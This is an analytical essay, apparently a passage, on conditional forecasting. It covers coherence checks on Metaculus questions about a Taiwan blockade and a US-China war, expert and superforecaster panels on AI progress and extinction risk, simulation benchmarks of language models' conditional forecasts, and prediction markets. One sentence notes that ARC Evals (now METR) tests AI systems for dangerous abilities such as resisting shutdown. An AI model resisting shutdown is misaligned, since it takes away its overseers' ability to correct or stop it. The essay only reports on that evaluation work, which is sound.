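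In November 2025, a crowd of 90 forecasters put the chance of a full-scale blockade of Taiwan at 40% by 2030 and 70% by 2035. These figures appear beside *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), a question on which 886 forecasters gave an invasion a 10% chance by 2028. If the 70% figure is anywhere near right, a conditional pair about AI progress under a blockade by 2035 would have a good chance of being scored on the branch where the blockade happens, but none of the pairs described here covers this.

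Other tournaments have covered parts of the chain separately. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether one of TSMC's chip factories would shut down before April 2024. The crowd's final forecast was 0% and no shutdown happened, but this was easy to predict by the closing date. Metaculus's tournament on Chinese AI chips asked whether a Chinese firm would order large numbers of domestic chips, whether one would order large numbers of American or allied chips, and whether a frontier Chinese AI model would appear before 2027. Metaculus asked these questions separately, although it would be natural to make the model question conditional on the chip orders.

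*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) aimed to assess how building neural networks into American or Chinese nuclear command systems might affect the risk of escalation. Metaculus professionals forecast whether either country would do this. Separately, they gave a 19% chance of an air or naval incident between American and Chinese forces before 2028, and a 27% chance of deadly Chinese military action in contested territory before then. Here too, the published forecasts do not include the chance of an incident with and without neural networks in the command systems.

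One answer did involve a conditional forecast. The question about neural networks could resolve yes only if public reporting confirmed the integration by 2038. One forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of integrating AI and a 35% chance of the public finding out if it did, which makes a 21% chance of a yes. For China the figures were 70% and 15%, so the chance of a yes was only about 11%, even though this forecaster thought China more likely to integrate AI. The group's median forecast was also higher for the United States (20%) than for China (15%), although the forecasters generally thought China more likely to integrate AI. Treating the 15% as the chance of Chinese integration would therefore badly underestimate the chance they gave it.

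### Do the published forecasts fit together?

Metaculus publishes enough numbers to test a few of its pairs against the law of total probability. The best case comes from November 2025, when forecasts of all three kinds were available for one pair. will_aldred (2024), in *US Says Will Use Nukes to Defend Taiwan?*, asked about the chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035. The 22 forecasters put it at 5% if the United States officially threatened to use nuclear weapons in Taiwan's defence, and 4.9% if it did not. On a separate question, 44 forecasters gave such a threat a 3% chance before 2030. The unconditional forecast of war should therefore have been:

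0.03 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.049 = 0.049

The actual figure was 15%, from the 575 forecasters on *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021). Changing the 3% could not produce 15%, because every weighted average of 5% and 4.9% lies between them.

If the 15%, the 3% and the 4.9% are all right, the chance of war after a nuclear threat would have to be 342%. Keeping that chance at 5% and raising the chance without a threat from 4.9% to 15.3% would make the forecasts consistent. But a world without an American nuclear threat is 97% likely, so forecasting war in that world is almost the same task as forecasting war with no condition. The small crowd and the large one therefore disagreed about how likely war is in general, which is little evidence of whether either group can reason about unusual conditions.

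Another pair supports this reading. In *US SLCM 2030*, will_aldred asked about the same war, with a condition concerning an American sea-launched cruise missile. By November 2024 the condition had come true, and Metaculus had annulled the other branch. Once a condition is known to be true, the conditional and unconditional forecasts should be equal. The six forecasters on the remaining branch said 10%, while the large crowd said 15% a year later. Three groups had put the chance of war at about 5%, 10% and 15%.

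The pair on an invasion of Taiwan is harder to judge. In June 2026, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?* gave an invasion a 10% chance if China disavowed the use of force and a 41% chance if it did not. In October 2025, 35 forecasters had given an official disavowal before 2030 a 0.1% chance, a figure listed beside Metaculus' *Invasion de Taiwan en 2025* (2025). If disavowal is that unlikely, the unconditional forecast of an invasion must also be 41%. An unconditional forecast of 25% would require a 52% chance of disavowal, 520 times the crowd's forecast. The 10% forecast for an invasion by 2028 can't be used to check the pair, because an invasion could come later.

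There is some reason to doubt the 41% chance of an invasion. Combined with the 46% chance that an invasion leads to American intervention and a Chinese attack on the United States, it implies a 19% chance of the whole sequence. Yet the large crowd put the chance of war between the two countries, from any cause, at 15%. The sequence would stay within 15% only if the chance of an invasion were about 33% or less. But these forecasts span 20 months, from October 2024 to June 2026, and the questions may define an attack and a war differently, so this is weaker evidence of incoherence than the nuclear-threat pair.

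Low participation could explain most of these mismatches. When only six or 22 people answer, the forecast depends heavily on who they are. In November 2024, eight forecasters answering will_aldred's question *Will there be nuclear conflict* put the chance of nuclear conflict between any of the United States, China and Taiwan by 2035 at 4%. A year later, with 28 forecasters, the forecast was 1.5%. The first eight may have changed their minds, but 20 newcomers with lower estimates would have had the same effect.

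Stale forecasts are the other likely cause. The nuclear-threat pair opened in April 2024, and some of its 22 forecasters may have answered that spring and never updated, while the main question on war kept attracting new forecasters. Forecasts on ordinary questions can go stale too. In November 2025 Metaculus showed a 15% chance of a US-China war before 2035 and also a 15% chance before 2050, from a crowd of 60. Together, these imply no chance that a first war breaks out in the fifteen years between, which hardly anyone can believe.

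None of this shows that any individual forecaster was incoherent, since different people answered different questions at different times. To find out, Metaculus would have to ask one group for all the forecasts on the same day.

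## What expert panels on AI show

Expert panels come closer to this because the same people answer a whole set of questions in one survey. Their conditional questions rarely involve war or chips, but their forecasts are still relevant because anyone estimating AI progress under a blockade starts from an expectation of progress without one. Experts' expectations of AI progress have mostly been too low.

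### The record on AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and related developments. Hadshar describes a four-stage process that rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The tournament's 89 superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and its 80 experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Those forecasts would receive Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. More surprises followed this one, which alone would not prove that either group was badly calibrated.

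Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and the advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
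|---|---|---|
| Todd: AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: AI's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters: share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

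Todd was more bullish than most on the first two, so the typical forecaster missed by even more.

The largest errors concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reported a median expert forecast of 60% that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters still gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year, according to Alexander. That September, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

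Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median answers to a survey about the end of 2025 were mostly close. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7%, although they were 20 points too low on Cybench, another benchmark. The scenario *AI 2027*, which described an unusually fast path to superhuman AI, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75%. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The tendency to forecast too low therefore applies to AI's capabilities, and correcting it does not justify raising every forecast about AI's consequences.

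These misses are also less independent than they look. Todd attributes many of his own to one uncertainty, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. It did, so forecasts that assumed a partial return to the older trend were all wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that forecasters have since raised their forecasts of AI progress. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

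The same survey also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047. Because these dates are conditional on AGI coming this century, someone who accepted the experts' numbers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The experts also gave a 75% conditional chance of AGI by 2065, which is 60% unconditionally (0.8 × 0.75), so the unconditional median date would fall between 2050 and 2065.

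If an unconditional forecast is wrong, the error is mostly in the forecast for the likelier branch. Suppose that AI's chance of reaching the threshold was 80% on a well-informed estimate, not the 49% the forecaster gave. With a 5% chance of a blockade, her forecast for a world without one should have been at least 79%, not 50%. The arithmetic does not show how wrong her 30% forecast for a world with a blockade was, but if she got it by subtracting 20 points from her no-blockade forecast, it is probably too low as well. She may also have overestimated the effect of a blockade, because one that begins after AI has reached the threshold cannot delay it.

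### Conditional trees

Panels can also help decide which conditions are worth asking about. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method for this at the institute, using the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, and then named earlier events that would change it substantially. An event had to be at least 10% likely, either outright or given an earlier event in the tree. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened and if it did not. (Linked in this way, the questions form a simple Bayesian network, a diagram of events with conditional probabilities.)

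The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change her forecast on another. A standard way to measure this uses the log score. Let H(p) be the expected log penalty of someone who believes an event has probability p and reports it honestly:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For an outcome A and a condition C, the value of information as a share of the maximum is then:

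[ H(P(A)) − P(C) × H(P(A\|C)) − P(not C) × H(P(A\|not C)) ] / H(P(A))

The numerator is how much she expects her penalty to fall if she learns whether C happens. The denominator is how much it would fall if an oracle told her whether A happens. The Forecasting Research Institute gives two numerical examples of questions that are 5–10% as informative as an oracle, and the formula gives 5.2% and 9.3% for those examples.

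For the blockade in the first table, the expected penalty is H(0.49), or 0.6929. Learning whether the blockade happens would reduce it to 0.05 × 0.6109 + 0.95 × 0.6931, or 0.6890. The value of information is therefore about 0.6% of the maximum, even though a blockade would lower the chance of A by 20 percentage points. If a blockade had a 50% chance, with the same two conditional forecasts, the value would be 3.1%. The measure is good for choosing which indicators to watch, but it gives little weight to unlikely disasters, so it is a poor guide to which contingencies to plan for.

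McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their trees with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant.

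A sample of eight forecasters is too small to establish anything but a large and consistent difference. If seven of the eight favoured the tree questions, a simple sign test would give a p-value of 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A few questions also dominate the averages. The best one, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, scored 6.34%, while the third-best scored only 1.68%. The scores measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and no one can test whether they will, or whether they would be right to, until the questions begin to resolve in 2030. The platform questions were also at a disadvantage, because people choose popular questions for being interesting in themselves, not as indicators of extinction.

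None of the top five questions from either source is about war. The only one about chips or regulation is a platform question on restricting computing power, which scored 0.13%. The interview rule may partly explain this, because an expert who gave a blockade of Taiwan a 5% chance could not have named it unless an earlier event in the tree made it more likely.

Two largely overlapping groups of experts differed even on whether a "warning shot" from AI would raise or lower the risk of extinction. In one study, experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems first stripped many people of their assets or freedoms. In a related study, experts thought escalating warning shots would lower the risk, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged when a reader asked. A warning shot could move forecasts in either direction because it is evidence that AI is dangerous but may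 also prompt governments to act. However, the two studies described different warning shots, and only four to six experts answered each question in the first.

### Two camps on AI risk

The related study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They spent eight weeks looking for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute their changed forecasts to the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the public and political attention to AI risk after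 GPT-4's release.

The question expected to narrow the camps' disagreement most was whether ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, would find that AI systems had certain dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap from 22.7 points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the two camps disagreed more about the long run, including how soon AI would far exceed human abilities and how well society would respond. When the forecasts covered a thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, the camps' medians were much closer, at 30% and 40%.

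The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary panels. But it suggests that experts with different views of AI will still disagree when a condition is added to the question. If a panel is split over when AI will reach a threshold, it will probably be split in both the "blockade" and "no blockade" branches, and the median of each branch won't show the split.

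### Forecasts under slow and fast AI progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked the same people for conditional forecasts, unconditional forecasts and the probability of each condition, which together are enough to check coherence. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The conditions were three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

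The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Weighting their median conditional forecasts by these figures gives the unconditional forecasts that they should roughly have made:

| Economists' median forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
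| Annual growth in labour productivity, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| Workers' share of output, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50.1% | 50% |

(The 57.0% comes from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.)

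Two rows match. In the other three, the unconditional forecast is too close to the slow scenario, given the 61% chance the economists assigned to faster progress. Medians need not average exactly, but that does not easily explain the productivity figures. One person who held these forecasts would put a 50% chance on a figure below 2.0% overall, but a smaller chance on it in both the moderate and rapid scenarios. Still, these are medians across many people, so they do not prove that any one economist was incoherent.

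Karger and colleagues also checked each person's forecasts for consistency. They emailed experts whose answers looked inconsistent and invited them to revise, then dropped anyone whose unconditional forecast still lay outside the range of their three conditional forecasts. For GDP growth, this removed five of the 69 economists, five of the 52 AI experts and three of the 38 superforecasters. It also removed 140 of the 401 members of the public (35%), whom they had not invited to revise. The experts may have been more careful from the start, or the emails may have helped.

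This is a lenient test, since any number between the slow and rapid forecasts passes. The researchers also compared each unconditional forecast with the weighted average, but their published rule, which may contain a misprint, flags only differences of more than five times the forecast itself. For labour force participation, which is now about 62%, only an unconditional forecast below about 17% could fail. A stricter check used the ranges people gave around their forecasts. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers implied a negative variance for the slow and moderate scenarios combined, which is impossible. Superforecasters tended to do better and the public worse, though some failures could come from the curves the researchers fitted to the answers.

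Specifying the pace of AI progress did little to resolve the economists' disagreement about its effects. Differences between the rapid scenario and the other two combined accounted for only 5% of the total variance in their forecasts of GDP growth in 2030. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16%, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios were accounted for 0.3%. Some of that 16% may arise because the economists interpreted "rapid" differently.

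The paper also estimates that rapid AI progress would eliminate about 10 million American jobs by 2050. Labour force participation is 4.2 points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, and the paper applies that gap to about 270 million adults. The paper notes in a footnote that worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate AI's effect.

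## What simulated worlds show

Simulations avoid this problem because researchers can save a world, change one thing in it and run both versions. They can also replay the saved world many times with different random numbers and count what happens. Suppose a simulated blockade begins in 50 of 1,000 replays, and AI reaches the threshold in 15 of those 50. P(A\|C) in that world is about 30%, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Running 20,000 replays would reduce the error to about 1.4 points. Researchers can therefore score a forecast about an unlikely condition without waiting for it to happen.

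### FOCUS

In 2017, IARPA, which ran the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, proposed a programme called FOCUS to test counterfactual forecasts. These are statements about what would have happened under different circumstances. Analysts who review a failure often conclude that, for example, double-checking their assumptions would have prevented it. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there was little research on whether such conclusions are accurate.

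In IARPA's FOCUS programme, hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations, which the organisers could rerun with the change the forecasters had been asked about. According to *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), the forecasters read reports of Civilization games played by AI players. Tetlock and Mellers entered a new team, the Good Judgment Project 2.0 (Luckbox, *The Superforecasters*). IARPA credits FOCUS with improving analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary of the programme gives no accuracy figures. The task also differed somewhat from forecasting a blockade, because someone making a counterfactual forecast can already know how events really turned out.

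### Learning one fact about a game

Lee and colleagues applied the same idea to 24 language models, from Llama 4 Scout to the much more capable Claude Fable. Their main test of conditional forecasts used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. The computer played all five civilisations in each of eight games. The researchers paused each game at turn 60 and replayed it 1,000 times from there to turn 210.

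Each model read a text report on a game's first 60 turns and answered a question, such as whether Ghana and the Sammarinese would reach a cease-fire by turn 120. The researchers then revealed one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that a third civilisation had gained at least four cities, and asked again. They call this a natural conditional because the fact arises by itself in some replays. The correct answer is the share of those replays in which the cease-fire happens.

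The test covered 400 pairs, each made up of a question and a fact. Every fact held in at least 100 of the 1,000 replays, so none was as unlikely as the blockade, which had a 5% probability.

Knowing the true probability allows a more precise score than usual. If the true probability is q and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is:

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

Even a perfect forecaster's score includes the second part, because the outcome itself is uncertain. The first part, the excess Brier score, measures only the forecaster's error. For example, a forecast of 50% when the true probability is 30% has an excess of 0.04. The square root of the average excess gives a typical error in percentage points.

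| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Average model, before learning the fact | 0.117 | 34 points |
| Average model, after learning the fact | 0.119 | 34 points |
| Best model (o3), after learning the fact | 0.089 | 30 points |
| Base rate from the other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 | 25 points |
| True unconditional probability, ignoring the fact | 0.015 | 12 points |

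The base rate is the average true probability of similar questions in the other seven games. No model beat it, even though it ignores the news, but the comparison is a little unfair because the models had not seen the other games. The last row is more informative. It shows that a forecaster who knew the exact unconditional probability of every event but ignored the news would have been off by only 12 points. The models were off by 34 points before they received any news, so most of their error came from misjudging how the games would go in general.

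The models usually updated their forecasts in the right direction, but by too much. In the 185 pairs where the fact changed the true probability by more than 5 points, the forecasts moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. Over all 400 pairs, however, they moved by an average of 17 points, while the true probability changed by only 7. The facts caused these large updates, rather than the repeated question. In a check on 100 pairs, forecasts moved by 19 points when the models were given a fact, but by only 3 when the researchers said there was no news.

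The models' average move rose about one point for each point of true change, but with wide scatter around that line (a correlation of 0.59), so the models were not just multiplying every update by the same factor. Given these two figures, the best guess at the true change is only about a third of the models' average move. A user with no other information about one of these games should therefore have trusted the direction of the updates but heavily discounted their size.

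Most of the loss in accuracy came from facts about the same quantity as the question, as when a model learned that a civilisation had lost three cities and then forecast how many it would have later. Updating on these facts, which appeared in 56 pairs, made 23 of the 24 models less accurate and raised the excess score by 0.053 on average. On the other 344 pairs, updating lowered it by 0.006. Lee and colleagues don't establish why. The models may have treated early losses as permanent, although most civilisations grew a lot after turn 60 and had time to recover. A forecast of chip output in 2032, given that output collapsed in 2030, has the same form and could go wrong in the same way.

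A model's score can improve after an update even when the update is the wrong size. Suppose a model says 50% when the true probability is 30%, and a new fact then lowers the true probability to 25%. If the model drops to 35%, it has moved 15 points when the fact warranted only 5. Yet it is now 10 points from the new true probability instead of 25, because the overreaction offset part of its original error.

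### Forecasting an epidemic under a vaccine

The models did much better on interventional questions, in which the researchers imposed the condition themselves. For these, Lee and colleagues used Starsim, a program that simulates how a disease spreads from person to person. They created four epidemics, each in a population of 5,000, that differed only in how easily the disease spread. The models read a report on the first 20 days and forecast the number of new infections by day 40 or day 60. Some versions of the report added that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21.

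The vaccine greatly reduced infections. In one of the epidemics, the median number of new infections by day 40 was 2,845 without it, 1,813 with a quarter of people vaccinated, 964 with half and 161 with 90%.

Because the answers were numbers, the researchers scored each model's whole range of estimates with a rule that extends the Brier score to quantities, and again subtracted the unavoidable part of the score. A baseline that ignored the vaccine had an excess score of 2.86. All 23 models that answered every question beat it, with scores from 0.18 to 1.82. That baseline was weak because it used infection counts from the other three epidemics. But 22 of the 23 models also scored better than they would have by repeating their own no-vaccine forecasts, so knowing about the vaccine helped them.

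These results do not show that models handle interventions better than news, because the two simulators differed in other ways. The vaccine changed the outcome far more than most facts in Freeciv did, and in 174 of the 400 Freeciv pairs the estimated change was below 3 points. Ignoring the condition therefore worked very badly in the epidemic simulator but fairly well in Freeciv. The epidemic report also gave the vaccine's efficacy and the rate of transmission, so a model could calculate roughly what would happen. Even so, the models did not make full use of the report. When there was no vaccine, textbook epidemic equations using only numbers from the report beat 17 of the 24 models.

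A fairer comparison would use both kinds of condition in one game. An earlier version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) made a start by altering saved Freeciv games, either switching a civilisation's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold. On average, each of nine models forecast the altered games more accurately when told about the change. But in a separate check, a tenth model, Claude Opus 4.5, did much worse when told of the switch to a republic, and its Brier score rose from about 0.17 to 0.36. These were small pilots, and each question resolved on a single continuation of the game.

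The effect of a Taiwan blockade on chip output is more like the vaccine question, because it would be large and a forecaster can work out much of it from known quantities. There are no agreed rules for working out how much a drop in chip supply would slow AI progress.

### Rare events

The models also overestimated the chance of unlikely events, which matters for any forecast conditional on a war. The best evidence comes from Micropolis, an open-source release of the city-building game SimCity. Lee and colleagues let 15 cities run without a mayor and asked the models about disasters, population and pollution. On 940 questions, the true probability was above zero but no more than 5%, and averaged 1.5%. Each model's average forecast on these questions was between 5% and 30%, and more capable models overestimated less.

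In Freeciv, the average forecasts on such questions were between 13% and 34%, while the true average was 2%. The models were particularly bad at forecasting unlikely wars between two named civilisations. Under a log score, their average error on these was about as large as that of a 30% forecast when the true probability is 2%. On unlikely civil wars, it was only as large as that of a 9% forecast.

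The Freeciv models also gave far too low a probability to events that were almost certain, so they were not biased towards drama in general. On questions in the middle range, their average forecast was 26% for events with a true chance of about 9%, and only 38% for events with a true chance of about 91%. Their forecasts barely separated likely events from unlikely ones, and forecasts that stay near 30% will be too high for any rare event. The models separated the two much better in Micropolis, so the overestimation there is harder to explain in this way.

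The method of selecting questions also exaggerates the bias. Suppose 100 worlds have identical reports, but an event has a 1% chance in 90 of them and a 41% chance in the other ten. The best possible forecast from the report is 5% in every world. If researchers then look only at the 90 worlds where the event is rare, that forecast will seem five times too high. Lee and colleagues selected their rare events by true probability in this way, and the models saw only a report, not the full state of the game. Some of the apparent bias is therefore unavoidable, but this effect is unlikely to explain averages as high as 30%.

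The number of questions asked at once also matters. In a follow-up with eight models and five of the cities, the models overestimated rare events by an average of 15 points when they got one question at a time, but by only 7 when they got 50 at once. GPT-5 Mini answered about a quarter of the single questions with exactly 65%, the number in the prompt's formatting example. Excluding all such answers reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

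Overestimating the chance of war would distort some parts of a joint forecast more than others. Suppose a forecaster gives a blockade a 20% chance when the true chance is 5%, and gives AI a 30% chance of reaching the threshold if the blockade happens and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Her error lowers her overall probability of AI reaching the threshold only from 49% to 46%, but it quadruples her probability that both events happen, from 1.5% to 6%.

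### From games to geopolitics

All of these results may understate what the models can do, because Lee and colleagues asked for the lowest reasoning setting that each model offered. When they raised seven models by one setting on 200 Freeciv questions, five improved, but all seven still did worse than someone who always said 50%. That check did not include learning a fact, so it remains possible that more reasoning would improve the size of the updates. In an earlier run of the epidemic questions at the models' default settings, the average excess score under vaccination was 0.47, compared with 0.65 at the lowest ones. (Both figures use an older method of calculating the true answers.)

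The models' unfamiliarity with Freeciv is a bigger obstacle to applying the results to geopolitics. Their training data contains a lot about real wars and governments, but probably little about how often computer-controlled civilisations make peace by turn 120. Their large errors in Freeciv are therefore a poor guide to their accuracy on ordinary political questions. Those errors may be a better guide to their accuracy on a blockade of Taiwan, which has no close precedent to supply a base rate. But the civilisations in Freeciv follow fixed rules, while real governments learn and try to surprise each other.

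It is also unclear whether people would do any better, because no comparable group of humans took the test. In the earlier version of the benchmark, Lee and colleagues had ten members of the public answer 24 numerical questions about two Freeciv games. Their combined forecast scored 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers (lower is better). The task was demanding and the group was tiny, so we can't infer from this how superforecasters would do.

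Across 18 models, the benchmark's combined score has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the leaderboard of a real-world contest, Metaculus's FutureEval, but this is little evidence that skill at conditional forecasts carries over to real events. The Freeciv questions about revealed facts make up only one of the score's nine parts, and the ranking on them agrees only weakly with the combined ranking (0.39).

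At least one weakness appears in both simulated and real data. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to forecast fast-growing series from their early data. When growth later broke down, as it does when an epidemic peaks, more capable models made worse long-range forecasts because they extrapolated the growth further. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62 on simulated epidemics. In real data, it was −0.54 for COVID-19 cases, −0.67 for American house prices and −0.59 for hyperinflation. More capable models did better on series that grew in a straight line before a similar crash. In a forecast of 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6's output mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but its median forecast still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

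Lee and colleagues later found what looks like the opposite error, underestimation. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile at most 25% of the time, but they did so 56% of the time in Freeciv at the longest range and 82% of the time in historical measles records. Both findings can be true, because a few enormous overestimates can dominate an average score even if most forecasts are too low.

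The supply of computing power for AI is also growing fast, and that trend could break. Warning the models that "the current trend may or may not continue" did not remove the problem for COVID-19 or hyperinflation. A question that begins "if China blockades Taiwan" gives a more specific warning, so the problem may be worse for unconditional forecasts and for the "no blockade" branch, where growth could still stop for a reason the question does not mention.

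## What prediction markets show

Traders in prediction markets bet on real events and lose money when they are wrong. The usual contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%.

### From prices to conditional probabilities

A conditional contract can take two forms. In one, the exchange refunds every trade if the condition fails. Suppose a contract on A given C costs p. The buyer gets $1 if both events happen, nothing if C happens without A, and p back if C doesn't happen. The price is fair if:

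p = P(C and A) + p × P(not C)

This rearranges to p = P(C and A) / P(C), which is the conditional probability, so anyone can read the price as the forecast.

In the other form, which has no refunds, the exchange sells one contract that pays $1 if C and A both happen and another that pays $1 if C happens without A. For the forecaster in the first table, the fair prices are 1.5 and 3.5 cents. Their sum, 5 cents, implies a 5% chance of C, and dividing the first price by the sum gives the 30% chance of A given C. When prices are this low, small errors change the implied chance a lot. If a careless trade raised the first price by one cent, the implied chance of A given C would jump from 30% to 42%.

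### Republican nominees in 1996

In early 1996 the Republican Party was choosing a candidate to run against President Bill Clinton. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange where people can invest up to $500 of real money, sold a pair of contracts of the second form for each leading contender. One Bob Dole contract paid $1 times the Republican share of the two-party vote, and the other paid $1 times the Democratic share. Both paid nothing if the party nominated someone else.

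Suppose these contracts cost 38 and 42 cents. The two vote shares add up to 100%, so the pair pays $1 if Dole is nominated, and its total price of 80 cents implies an 80% chance of his nomination. Dividing 38 by 80 gives Dole a forecast vote share of 47.5%, a five-point loss.

Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, found a similar pattern in the real prices. Between 4 February and 13 March, the prices implied that Clinton would beat Dole by an average of 5.2 points, and he went on to win by 9.2. They gave the other Republicans an average lead over Clinton of 0.9 points. Berg and Rietz concluded that the Republican Party could have used the prices to pick a better candidate.

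There is little evidence for that conclusion. Only Dole was nominated, so the election tested just one of the five pairs. An outsider would probably have won the nomination because the public had warmed to him, so some of the rivals' apparent advantage may be confounding. The rivals' prices were also erratic. By early March Dole's chance of the nomination was above 90%, which left less than 10 cents for all the other pairs combined. If both contracts in a pair cost 2 cents, a one-cent rise in the Republican contract turns a tie into a 20-point lead. Traders exchanged only about 8,900 of the conditional contracts in this period, each paying at most $1.

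Colin Powell, a popular retired general, had ruled himself out before these contracts existed. Berg and Rietz therefore compared the daily prices of two ordinary markets, one on whether anyone would put Powell's name forward at the convention and one on whether Clinton would win the election. When Powell's chance rose by 10 points, Clinton's fell by about 0.4 points. At that rate, Clinton's chance would fall from 45% to 41% as Powell's rose from 0% to 100%. This is a modest effect for a candidate the paper describes as strong, although Powell's name could have been put forward without his winning the nomination. Clinton's price rose sharply on the news of Powell's withdrawal, which is better evidence of Powell's effect than the overall correlation.

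### Oil and share prices before the Iraq war

Berg and Rietz suggested that exchanges could also sell oil futures conditional on a war in the Middle East. Such contracts would have been useful in the winter of 2002–03, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq. *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2003) used unconditional prices to estimate oil prices conditional on war. It is the nearest precedent for using markets to link a war to an economic outcome.

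They used the "Saddam Security", a contract on the Irish betting exchange Tradesports that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer Iraq's leader by a given date. They treated its price as the probability of war. The June 2003 contract implied a probability of 80% in late September, 37% in November and 75% in early February. As a check, they compared these prices with the odds of war that the journalist William Saletan published in *Slate*. The two series had a correlation of 0.88, even though Saletan said he had not known about the betting.

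The method relies on the law of total probability. If w is the chance of war, today's oil price should be roughly:

w × (expected price if war) + (1 − w) × (expected price if no war)

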